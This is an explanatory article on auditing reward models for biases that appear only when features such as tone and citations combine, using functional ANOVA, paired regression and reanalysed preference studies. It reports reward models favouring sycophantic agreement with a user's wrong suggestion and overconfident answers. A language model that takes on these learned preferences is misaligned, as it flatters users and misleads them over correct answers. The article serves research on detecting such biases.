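# Finding reward model biases that appear only when features combine

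## Reward models, their biases and what an interaction is

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a reward model's errors tend to reappear in the language models trained with it. Auditors usually look for these errors one property at a time, for example by checking whether longer answers or answers with bulleted lists score higher on average. This method misses some errors because they depend on a combination of properties. If citations raise the scores of confident answers and lower the scores of hesitant ones, the average effect of a citation can be zero.

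### Training on preference pairs

The usual procedure goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. First, contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two answers and a label for the one the contractor preferred. OpenAI trained a reward model on pairs from about 33,000 prompts. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

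Under the hood, a reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the default design: a small linear layer turns the network's final internal state into one number. To connect that number to the labels, one needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives

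$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference in scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. A difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 0.8 means the higher-scoring answer has a 69% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 means it has an 88% chance.

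Training then minimises the average, over all preference pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the answer that the labeler chose and $y_r$ the one that lost. If the chosen answer scores 0.8 higher, the loss on that pair is 0.37; if it scores 0.8 lower, the loss is 1.17. Nothing in this formula refers to *why* the labeler chose. Any property of the text that helps to predict the label will lower the loss, whether it is accuracy or bold type. And since the network is a flexible function of the whole text, it can learn products of properties as easily as sums.

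Reinforcement learning is the best-known use of the scores. Another use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reward models can also replace human labelers. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used them to score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, paired the best-scoring answer with the worst, and trained language models on the pairs.

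Reward models no longer supply all the reward in language model training. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer alternative called rubrics, which are explicit criteria that another language model checks one by one. A formula then combines the verdicts into a score. Lambert places RLHF mainly in the stage of training that deals with style and with preferences too subtle to write down. Tone and formatting matter a lot in that stage, and correctness is hard to check.

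### Features and biases

A feature is a measurable property of a prompt or an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a real number. Examples include length in tokens and yes-or-no properties, such as whether the answer contains a list.

A reward model bias is a consistent preference of the reward model for something that people, judging with care, do not want. A raw preference rate can't establish a bias by itself, because people may share the preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models they tested favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people mostly favoured it too. The models'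 preferences differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

The biases that researchers report most often concern length, sycophancy, overconfidence and formatting. A reward model with length bias gives longer answers higher scores even when they are no more useful. Sycophancy bias favours answers that agree with the user, and overconfidence bias favours flat assertions over hedged ones. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) documented strong preferences for lists, bold text, links and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models. It also showed that biased examples can instil such a preference even when they make up less than 1% of the data. These problems persist despite several years of attempts to fix them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested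 five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and found length, sycophancy and overconfidence biases in all five.

But the direction of a bias can differ between models. To test length bias, Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalised padding so heavily that they scored some concise wrong answers above padded correct ones. The overconfidence bias was more consistent across models. When a correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. To test sycophancy, the team kept only the questions that a reward model got right unaided, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured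 the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built a harsher test from human-labelled pairs in which a length or formatting bias would favour the answer that people rejected. Before any correction, five reward models gave the human choice the higher score in only 20% to 51% of these pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. Liu and colleagues chose the pairs for this conflict, so the figures don't indicate error rates on ordinary prompts, but style clearly had a large effect on the scores when it conflicted with human judgement.

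Even a tiny bias can decide which answer is chosen. Shinoda and colleagues give the example of two answers on why leaves change colour in autumn. One is correct and plain, while the other is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the correct one at −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives the false answer only a 50.4% chance of being preferred, but best-of-N sampling over these two answers would return it every time.

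### Main effects and interactions

Most of these measurements are marginal analyses, which examine one feature and average over the rest. A small artificial example shows what averaging can hide.

Take answers that are all equally good. Let $a$ be +1 if an answer has a confident tone and −1 if it has a hesitant one. Let $b$ be +1 if it contains a citation and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose that a reward model adds $0.4ab$ to the score, so that the four kinds of answer receive these amounts:

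| | No citation ($b=-1$) | Citation ($b=+1$) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident ($a=+1$)** | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| **Hesitant ($a=-1$)** | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| **Average** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main effect of a feature is the change in score when that feature changes, averaged over the values of the other features. Adding a citation raises a confident answer's score by 0.8 and lowers a hesitant answer's score by the same amount. If the two tones are equally common, the main effect of a citation is zero. The main effect of tone is also zero, by the same calculation. An auditor who tests each feature separately will report that neither affects the score.

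A reward difference of 0.8 gives a $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ chance of winning, so a confident answer with a citation beats a confident answer without one in 69% of comparisons, although neither is better. Among hesitant answers, the one with the citation loses 69% of the time. When the two groups are pooled, answers with citations win exactly half their comparisons.

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. With two features one can compute it as a difference of differences: the effect of a citation in confident answers minus its effect in hesitant ones, here $0.8-(-0.8)=1.6$. More generally, any four scores fit the form

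$$r = \mu + \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab.$$

With balanced features, the main effects are $2\alpha$ and $2\beta$, and the difference of differences is $4\gamma$. The example has $\alpha=\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.4$. The order of an interaction is the number of features involved, so this one has order two. It is also a *pure* interaction, meaning that none of its features has a main effect. If the reward model had added $0.3a+0.4ab$ instead, tone would have shown up in the averages and given the auditor a reason to look closer. Exact cancellation is an extreme case that depends on how common each feature is, but a main effect too small to notice would hide the interaction almost as well.

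Sycophancy is a bias that appears only when features combine. Suppose a user suggests option A or B, and the answer endorses A or B. A sycophantic reward model gives a higher score when the two match. If users suggest both options equally often, neither the suggestion nor the endorsement alone raises the score on average. Researchers still found the bias because they had a word for the combination, "agreement", and could measure it as a feature itself. There is no such word for a confident tone combined with a citation, and few auditors would think to test for it.

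Not every interaction is a bias. Fein and colleagues say that in a good reward model, a hedge should never raise the score of a correct answer or lower the score of a wrong one. If hedging affects the score at all, following this rule means that hedging and correctness interact, which is desirable. The models they tested did not show this interaction, since all of them scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. In the $0.4ab$ example, the interaction is a bias because all four kinds of answer are stipulated to be equally good. With real answers, somebody could reasonably object that a confident claim should come with a source, and part of the effect would then be legitimate.

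### Auditing the data and auditing the model

One can look for an interaction in the human preference data or in the trained reward model, and these are very different objects.

Preference data are finite and noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the contractors whose labels went into training agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), which uses a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, describes the signal as weak, noisy and highly subjective: a labeler may weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the label records only the winner. Suppose that labelers had the $0.4ab$ bias and that the four kinds of answer were equally common. In half of all random pairs, the two answers would have the same value of $ab$, so the label would carry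 no trace of the bias. In each of the other pairs, the single label would favor the answer with the higher $ab$ with a probability of only 69%. Auditors often can't get the data at all. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

A trained reward model, by contrast, will score any text, as often as an auditor likes. The auditor can therefore fill in the table's four cells by scoring four versions of one answer, without human labels. But someone has to write versions that differ only in tone and citation, and choose the prompts. Lamparth and colleagues call the prompts and answers used to test a reward model the audit distribution. They stress that a language model in training will produce a different distribution, on which the reward model can rely more or less on a given feature.

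The two audits can disagree because many reward functions fit the same preference data, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, and collecting more comparisons does not remove the ambiguity. Bharadwaj and colleagues found such a disagreement on their rewritten pairs, where the exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a reward model. The newer models that penalised padding in tests by Fein and colleagues were trained on datasets that had been curated to remove a preference for length. The absence of a bias in the data is therefore weak evidence of its absence in the model. Queries can measure an interaction in the model's scores very precisely, but only human judgement can establish that the interaction is unwanted.

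Evidence on biases that depend on combinations of features comes from several kinds of work. Some researchers fit statistical models with product terms to human preference pairs. Others rewrite answers under controlled conditions, or query a reward model and compute interaction scores from its outputs. Geneticists have tested many search methods on a closely related problem, finding variants that matter only in combination. Training runs provide the most direct evidence of harm because they show what a language model learns from the biased scores.

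## When a bias disappears from every single-feature average

In the $0.4ab$ example, both averages were exactly zero because the two tones were equally common, as were answers with and without citations. Real test sets are rarely this balanced. To work out when a bias disappears from the averages, we need a standard way to divide a score between single features and their combinations.

### Dividing a score into terms

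Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) is the usual way. It writes the score of an answer with features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ as

$$r = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x_1,\dots,x_d).$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average score. Each $f_i$ depends on one feature, each $f_{ij}$ on a pair, and so on up to a term that depends on all the features.

Without a further rule, these terms are arbitrary. Suppose an auditor codes the features as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, with $A=1$ for a confident tone and $B=1$ for a citation. The four scores in the example then fit the formula

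$$r = 0.4 - 0.8A - 0.8B + 1.6AB.$$

Now each feature has a coefficient of −0.8, although neither has a main effect. The −0.8 on tone is the effect of confidence in answers *without* a citation. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, give a similar warning about logical functions. A bonus for answers with both features and a bonus for answers with at least one of them look like different interactions, but subtracting what the single features explain leaves the same checkerboard pattern in both, with opposite signs.

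The rule that settles the matter is that each term must be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller subset of its features:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_S(x_S)\,g(x_T)\big]=0 \quad\text{for every } T\subsetneq S \text{ and every function } g.$$

Whatever a single feature can explain therefore goes into the single-feature terms, and a pair term holds only what is left. If the features are independent, the terms have simple formulas:

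$$f_i = \mathbb{E}[r\mid x_i]-f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[r\mid x_i,x_j]-f_i-f_j-f_0.$$

The rule works for dependent features too. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that for features with finitely many values, the terms are unique as long as every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

For independent features that take the values −1 and +1 equally often, the decomposition becomes an expansion in products of features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, set out the equivalence:

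$$r=\sum_{S} w_S \prod_{i\in S}x_i, \qquad w_S=\mathbb{E}\Big[r\prod_{i\in S}x_i\Big].$$

The coefficient of a product is the average of the score times that product. In the example, the scores are +0.4 where $ab=1$ and −0.4 where $ab=-1$, so $w_{ab}=0.4$. The same calculation gives $w_a=w_b=0$. Because the products are uncorrelated, the variance of the score is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Here $ab$ accounts for all of it.

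With ten features there are 1,024 coefficients: one constant, ten for single features, 45 for pairs and 968 for larger combinations. A marginal analysis estimates the ten single-feature coefficients. Making those estimates more precise doesn't measure any of the 1,013 coefficients for combinations.

### The main effect of one feature depends on the frequency of the other

Now let citations appear in a share $p$ of answers, so that the mean of $b$ is $\mathbb{E}[b]=2p-1$. Changing the tone from hesitant to confident changes the score by

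$$0.4b-(-0.4b)=0.8b.$$

Averaged over the answers, the main effect of tone is $0.8\,\mathbb{E}[b]$, which is zero only if exactly half of the answers have citations. If 80% have them, $\mathbb{E}[b]=0.6$ and the main effect is 0.48, so an auditor would report a bias towards confident answers. If 20% have them, the main effect is −0.48, and the auditor would report a bias towards hesitant answers, even though the reward model is the same. The main effect of tone thus depends on the share of answers with citations. The main effect of citations is $0.8\,\mathbb{E}[a]$, which stays at zero as long as the two tones are equally common.

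For the general two-feature score $\mu+\alpha a+\beta b+\gamma ab$, the main effect of $a$ is $2(\alpha+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b])$. It is zero whenever $\alpha=-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b]$, which can happen even when the test set is far from balanced. For example, if the reward is $-0.24a+0.4ab$, the main effect of tone is −0.48 on a balanced test set and zero when 80% of the answers have citations.

Whether an interaction is pure therefore depends on both the reward and the distribution, meaning the weight given to each combination of features. Lengerich and colleagues trained simple models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The sizes of the main effects varied considerably with the weights they chose, even though the model's predictions stayed the same.

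This creates an awkward situation for careful auditors. A test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer is good experimental practice, and it is also the design in which a $0.4ab$ bias disappears completely from the averages. (It is the best design for measuring the interaction too, but only if the auditor thinks to calculate it.)

When features are correlated, even the meaning of "average over the rest" is open. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, compare three common ways to take a feature out of consideration: fix it at a reference value, average over its overall distribution, or average over its distribution given the features that remain. Suppose that 75% of answers are confident, and that citations appear in 90% of the confident answers and 30% of the hesitant ones. For the $0.4ab$ reward, the three methods give these effects of tone:

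| How the auditor treats citations | Effect of a confident tone |
|---|---|
| Test only answers without a citation | −0.80 |
| Average over all answers' citation rate (75%) | +0.40 |
| Compare confident answers with hesitant ones as they occur | +0.16 |

All three figures are correct. The second is the main effect defined earlier. The first can't cancel because it isn't averaged over citations, but its sign depends on the reference value.

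### How exact the balance must be

An audit can miss the bias even when the effects don't cancel exactly, and a smaller audit can miss it over a wider range of citation frequencies. Suppose an auditor rewrites 200 answers to switch their tone and averages the changes in score. Each change is +0.8 or −0.8, so the average has a standard error of about 0.057 when about half the answers have citations. A conventional test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an average of about 0.16, which corresponds to citations in 60% of answers. If between 40% and 60% of answers have citations, the test has more than a 20% chance of missing the bias. With 2,000 answers, that range narrows to 47–53%.

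That calculation assumes perfect rewrites and a reward model that the auditor can query. Human labels carry much less information. With 200 pairs labeled by people who follow the Bradley-Terry model with this bias, the range widens to roughly 24% to 76%.

Geneticists have studied the same problem in simulations. *Failure to Replicate a Genetic Association May Provide Important Clues* (Greene, Penrod and colleagues, 2009) describes 30 models in which two genetic variants jointly affect the risk of a disease, and neither has a main effect if both have a frequency of 0.5. The researchers varied the frequency of one variant and measured the power to detect a main effect of the other, which is the probability that a test would find it. In one model, with 800 patients and 800 healthy people, the power was close to 100% at a frequency of 0.3 and about 60% at 0.4, and a shift of 0.07 reduced it from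 80% to 20%. In most of the models, a shift of less than 0.1 had the same effect.

Greene and colleagues also found that a variant could appear protective in one sample and harmful in another, even though the underlying model was the same. They recommend testing for interactions when a finding fails to replicate. The same advice applies to reward models. If two audits of one model find a bias in opposite directions, a plausible cause is that some other feature was more common in one audit's data than in the other's.

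Changes that cancel in the average are still visible individually. In the $0.4ab$ example, each rewrite moves the score by 0.8 in one direction or the other, so a plot of the 200 changes would show two clusters far from zero. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) proposes a method that compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect in context. It reports the average *absolute* difference as well as the average, because positive and negative values can cancel. In a model of medical insurance costs, the part of smoking's effect that depended on other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. For a reward model, checking the spread of changes requires no extra scoring, because the average is already computed from them, but a wide spread is only a hint, since uneven rewriting also produces one.

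### Features of the prompt cancel unless they interact

Some main effects can never appear in preference pairs. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so anything in the score that depends on the prompt alone is the same for both. If $r(x,y)=s(x)+t(x,y)$, then

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=t(x,y_1)-t(x,y_2),$$

and $s(x)$ drops out of the Bradley-Terry probability. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, spell out the consequence: one can add any function of the prompt to a reward model without changing its training loss on preference pairs or its ranking of answers to any prompt.

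So a feature of the prompt can influence a preference only by interacting with a feature of the answer. Let $u$ be +1 for a technical prompt and −1 for a casual one, and let $a$ be +1 for an answer with jargon and −1 for one without. With a reward of $\delta u+\alpha a+\eta ua$, the difference between two answers is

$$(\alpha+\eta u)(a_1-a_2).$$

The coefficient $\delta$ drops out, leaving $\eta$. Sycophancy has this form because it combines a user's suggestion in the prompt with an endorsement in the answer.

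Interactions between prompt and answer are therefore easier to miss than interactions within an answer. Two main effects might have revealed them, but the prompt's main effect never shows up in comparisons. The main effect of jargon is $2(\alpha+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[u])$, which depends on the mix of prompts, and researchers often balance that mix on purpose. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses 1,000 prompts from each of four categories. In a test set like that, a bias that favours jargon in two categories and penalises it equally in the other two would average to zero.

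In practice, the prompt-only part of the score varies systematically with the prompt, though in theory it may be arbitrary. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from each of five language models and tried to predict the average score from the prompt alone. For one reward model, a simple linear predictor explained between 46% and 59% of the variance. An auditor who compares the raw scores of answers to different prompts can therefore mistake a difference between prompts for an effect of the answers. For example, if citations are more common in answers to prompts that score highly anyway, they will seem to raise the score.

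Prompt-only terms also matter when developers filter a whole dataset by score, because they affect which prompts' answers are kept. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of six reward models to select the top 30% of a pool of answers, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score an estimate of its prompt's average. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

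Features of the prompt and features of the answer should also be analyzed differently. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) distinguish treatments, which could have been different for the same individual, from intrinsic characteristics, which help to define the individual. They warn that averaging a treatment's effect over an intrinsic characteristic "may be essentially meaningless". In one of their examples, men who drank a lot of coffee had about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease, but women showed no such reduction, so an average over both sexes would describe neither. In a preference pair, the prompt corresponds to the individual and the features of the answer are the treatments. An auditor should therefore report the effect of jargon separately for technical and casual prompts, even if the average effect is well above zero.

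### The list of features decides what counts as an interaction

Whether a bias is an interaction at all depends on how the auditor describes the answers. Suppose that "confident with a citation" is itself on the list of features. Those answers score +0.4 in the example, and the other three kinds average −0.13, so a single-feature comparison finds a difference of 0.53. The formula with 0/1 coding makes the same point. Call the product $AB$ a feature $K$, and

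$$r = 0.4-0.8A-0.8B+1.6K$$

has no product terms left. The interaction has turned into a sum of single-feature effects.

But $K$ is determined by $A$ and $B$, so only four of the eight combinations of $A$, $B$ and $K$ can occur, and the decomposition is no longer guaranteed to be unique. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) excludes this situation by assuming that no group of features is a function of another group. Ferrere and colleagues allow it in their 2026 paper and prefer the simplest decomposition, which here would be the one without products. They also point out the opposite danger, that if an auditor splits one feature with several categories into a set of yes-or-no features, the new features can appear to interact merely because of the coding.

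The way we describe the four kinds of answer affects whether an audit of single features finds the bias, but not the score each kind receives. A list of features written by hand will contain only the combinations that people have already named. Adding every pair to the list would solve the problem for combinations of two features, but would require 45 more tests for ten features and 4,950 more for a hundred.

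An alternative is to take the features from inside the reward model. The last layer is usually linear, so it can't multiply tone by citation. If the score contains $0.4ab$, the earlier layers must already have computed the product, or something equivalent, and encoded it in the final internal state. Every bias is then a sum of separate contributions at the last layer, and the difficulty is finding out what each one represents.

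One tool for finding such biases is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the state into a list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs the state from that list. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If the dictionary happens to contain a feature for confident answers with citations, a single-feature analysis will find the bias.

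The autoencoder may not represent the combination as a single feature. It might spread the combination over several features, or lose part of it in the reconstruction. Even if one feature does respond to confident answers with citations, a researcher might notice only the citations and label it "citations". The researcher would then see the effect on the score but attribute it to the wrong trait. Features from earlier layers can also still interact, because the layers above them are not linear.

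BiasReducer, the correction method of Liu and colleagues, can reintroduce the problem inside the network because it relies on a hand-written list of attributes. Its encoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but reserves one coordinate for each attribute on the list, such as length or confidence. For each attribute $j$, the method finds the direction $C_j$ in the internal state that varies with the attribute's coordinate $z_j$, and reduces the last layer's reliance on that direction. The size of the edit is proportional to $w\cdot C_j$, where $w$ holds the last layer's weights. Since the score is linear in the internal state, this quantity is the covariance between the score and the attribute.

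In the idealised case where the coordinate for confidence tracks $a$ exactly, and tone is balanced and independent of citations, the covariance with a $0.4ab$ reward is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(0.4ab,\,a)=0.4\,\mathbb{E}[b].$$

With balanced citations, the average that both the audit and the edit depend on is zero, so the method would leave the bias untouched. Liu and colleagues still improved accuracy on all three of their benchmarks, by 7 to 18 percentage points on average, which suggests that attribute-by-attribute methods can remove plenty of bias.

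### Are pure interactions a knife-edge case?

A sceptic can object that this depends on a coincidence. The main effects vanish exactly only if the coefficients and frequencies satisfy an exact equation, and there is no reason they should. Many features of text are far from balanced. So if an interaction matters, some of it should nearly always show up in the single-feature averages, where an ordinary audit will detect it.

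Genetics has the best-developed version of this argument. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (2008), Hill, Goddard and Visscher calculated how much of the variance from a pair of interacting variants would appear as single-variant effects. For an interaction that has no such effects when both variants have a frequency of 0.5, the share rises quickly as the variants become rarer or more common. The same calculation for the $0.4ab$ reward gives somewhat lower figures, because people carry two copies of most genes, whereas an answer has only one tone.

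| Frequency of both features | Main effect of each in $0.4ab$ | Share of variance in single-feature terms, $0.4ab$ | Same share for two gene variants (Hill and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.16 | 8% | 14% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 28% | 43% |
| 80% | 0.48 | 53% | 69% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 78% | 88% |

Hill and colleagues also examined 86 traits in Australian twins. Identical twins were on average about twice as similar as fraternal twins, as expected if the effects of gene variants mostly add up. They concluded that interactions between genes are unlikely to produce much interaction *variance*. Berrington de González and Cox likewise say that interactions that reverse the direction of an effect are relatively rare in their field, which is mostly epidemiology.

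The objection is right about exact cancellation, but an audit with limited power can also miss near-pure interactions, which occur over a range of frequencies rather than at a single point. At a frequency of 60%, single-feature terms hold only 8% of the variance, and an audit of 200 rewritten answers has about an 80% chance of detecting them. The chance is lower if the frequency is closer to balance or the audit is smaller or noisier.

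Even when an interaction leaks into the single-feature averages, the auditor can't tell from them what has leaked. *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* answers the argument from variance by separating two meanings of epistasis, the geneticists' word for interaction between variants. One is how genes act together and the other is the variance this produces, and only the second depends on how common the variants are. Genes that interact strongly can therefore produce single-variant variance. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a study of the wildflower *Mimulus guttatus*, found this in a real population. Interactions increased the single-variant variance of most traits on average, though they reduced it at some combinations of frequencies.

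This mistake can lead a developer to make a reward model's bias worse for some answers. If the two tones were equally common in the audit where 80% of answers had citations, the auditor would measure a main effect of 0.48 and conclude that the model favours confidence. Suppose the developer corrects this by subtracting $0.24a$ from the score. The average effect of tone is now zero, but the bias towards confidence among answers with citations has fallen only from 0.8 to 0.32, and the bias towards hesitancy among answers without them has grown from 0.8 to 1.28.

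The corrected reward, $0.4ab-0.24a$, is a pure interaction on that distribution. Its remaining biases cancel on average because of the correction, not by coincidence. Any method that brings a feature's average effect to zero, whether by editing the model or by rebalancing its training data, imposes the equation $\alpha=-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b]$. For example, if people prefer long answers to open-ended questions and short answers to factual ones, a dataset curated until length makes no difference on average will still contain both preferences. A later audit of average length bias will miss them.

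## Evidence from human preference data

If labelers like citations in confident answers and dislike them in hesitant ones, the pattern is present in the preference data even when neither tone nor citations affects their choices on average. Adding just one term to a standard regression is enough to detect the pattern, but it is easy to add the wrong term.

### Regression with a product term

Suppose that labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that each answer's score is $\alpha a+\beta b+\gamma ab$, plus anything that depends on the prompt alone. The chance that they prefer the first of two answers is then

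$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\alpha(a_1-a_2)+\beta(b_1-b_2)+\gamma(a_1b_1-a_2b_2)\big).$$

This is a logistic regression with three predictors and no intercept. The predictors are the differences between the two answers in tone, in citations, and in the product of tone and citations. To test for an interaction, a researcher fits the model with and without the product term and checks whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

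The usual interaction term in a regression, the product of two predictors, doesn't work for pairs. Here it would be $(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2)$. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of both differences, so their product stays the same. But a swap has to turn a 69% chance of winning into a 31% chance, and a term that stays the same can only favour whichever answer comes first. The table compares the two terms for the $0.4ab$ bias.

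| First answer | Second answer | $a_1b_1-a_2b_2$ | $(a_1-a_2)(b_1-b_2)$ | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, citation | Confident, no citation | 2 | 0 | 69% |
| Confident, no citation | Confident, citation | −2 | 0 | 31% |
| Confident, citation | Hesitant, no citation | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Hesitant, no citation | Confident, citation | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Confident, no citation | Hesitant, citation | 0 | −4 | 50% |

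With features coded as −1 and +1, the product of differences is nonzero only when the answers differ in both tone and citations. In those pairs, $ab$ is the same for both answers, so the bias does not affect the choice and the pairs carry no information about the interaction. The product of differences is therefore the wrong term for detecting it.

The product of differences can also produce a false positive. Many datasets list the chosen answer first, so the first answer always wins. If confident answers tend to have more citations, this product is usually positive, and the regression will give it a positive coefficient whatever people prefer. Shuffling the order of the answers within each pair removes this artefact.

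A little algebra shows what the correct term measures:

$$a_1b_1-a_2b_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(b_1+b_2)(a_1-a_2)+\tfrac{1}{2}(a_1+a_2)(b_1-b_2).$$

The effect of a difference in tone depends on how common citations are in the pair, and vice versa. Computing the interaction term requires the features of each answer, not just the differences between answers. For a feature $u$ of the prompt, which both answers share, the term reduces to $u(a_1-a_2)$.

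### The HH-RLHF feature study

Oprea and Bâra argue that interactions matter in a real preference dataset. They used Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, which has 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. Each pair is two versions of a conversation that end in different assistant replies.

Chosen and rejected texts looked nearly the same when compared one feature at a time. Chosen texts averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A refusal detector flagged 72–73% of both groups, and similarity to the prompt had almost the same distribution in both. The correlation with preference was about 0.017 for sentiment and −0.007 for markers of politeness. Toxicity was close to zero in both groups, although the rejected texts included more extreme cases.

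Some of these comparisons may understate the single-feature effects. The dataset stores each reply with the conversation before it, and the longest chosen and rejected texts both had 10,991 characters. If Oprea and Bâra measured whole conversations, the shared text would have diluted any difference between the replies. Pooling replies across prompts can also hide differences. If every chosen reply were slightly less toxic than the rejected one, toxicity would predict every choice, but the pooled distributions could overlap almost completely because prompts differ so much.

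Oprea and Bâra then trained reward models with four extra inputs: length, a toxicity score, the refusal indicator and similarity to the prompt. These inputs improved all ten of the base language models they tried. They also added the features separately to the text-only model. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

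| Inputs | ROC-AUC | Gain over text only |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | – |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Text and all four features | 0.84 | 0.10 |

They emphasise that the four features together give a much larger gain than any single one, and attribute this to "joint, nonlinear and context-dependent interactions". But several useful features usually outperform one even if they don't interact. In a pure interaction, neither feature would help alone, but the two together would help a lot. Here the separate gains add up to 0.16, more than the joint gain of 0.10.

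The sum is a crude benchmark, since ROC-AUC can't exceed 1 and gains in it needn't add up even when the features' effects do. A better benchmark comes from assuming that each feature contributes independent, normally distributed evidence and that the model adds it up. The single-feature results would then predict a ROC-AUC of about 0.86 for all four features together, slightly above the 0.84 that Oprea and Bâra measured. So the table gives no reason to assume an interaction.

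The result doesn't rule out an effect that appears only when features combine, either. The reward model's formula includes products of its four features with the network's internal representation of the text, but the paper doesn't compare this model with one that has the same four features and no products. The paper also reports no standard errors for these figures.

One of their examples is more suggestive. They applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of a text, to a pair of replies in a conversation about drinking. The word "alcohol" contributed +0.72 in the chosen reply, which recommended breathing exercises, and only +0.14 in the rejected one, where the assistant said it was glad that the user enjoyed drinking. A model that gave each word a fixed weight would not normally show such a gap. But this is a single pair, and it is evidence about the trained model, not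 the labelers.

### Conjoint analysis

Political scientists and market researchers study preferences over bundles of features with a standard experiment called conjoint analysis. Participants choose between two profiles, such as job applicants or political candidates, with randomly drawn attributes. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (Goplerud, Imai and Pashley, 2022) reanalyses a well-known example in which 1,407 American adults each saw five pairs of immigrants and chose whom to admit. The profiles had nine attributes, including education, profession and country of origin, with more than 1.4 million possible combinations.

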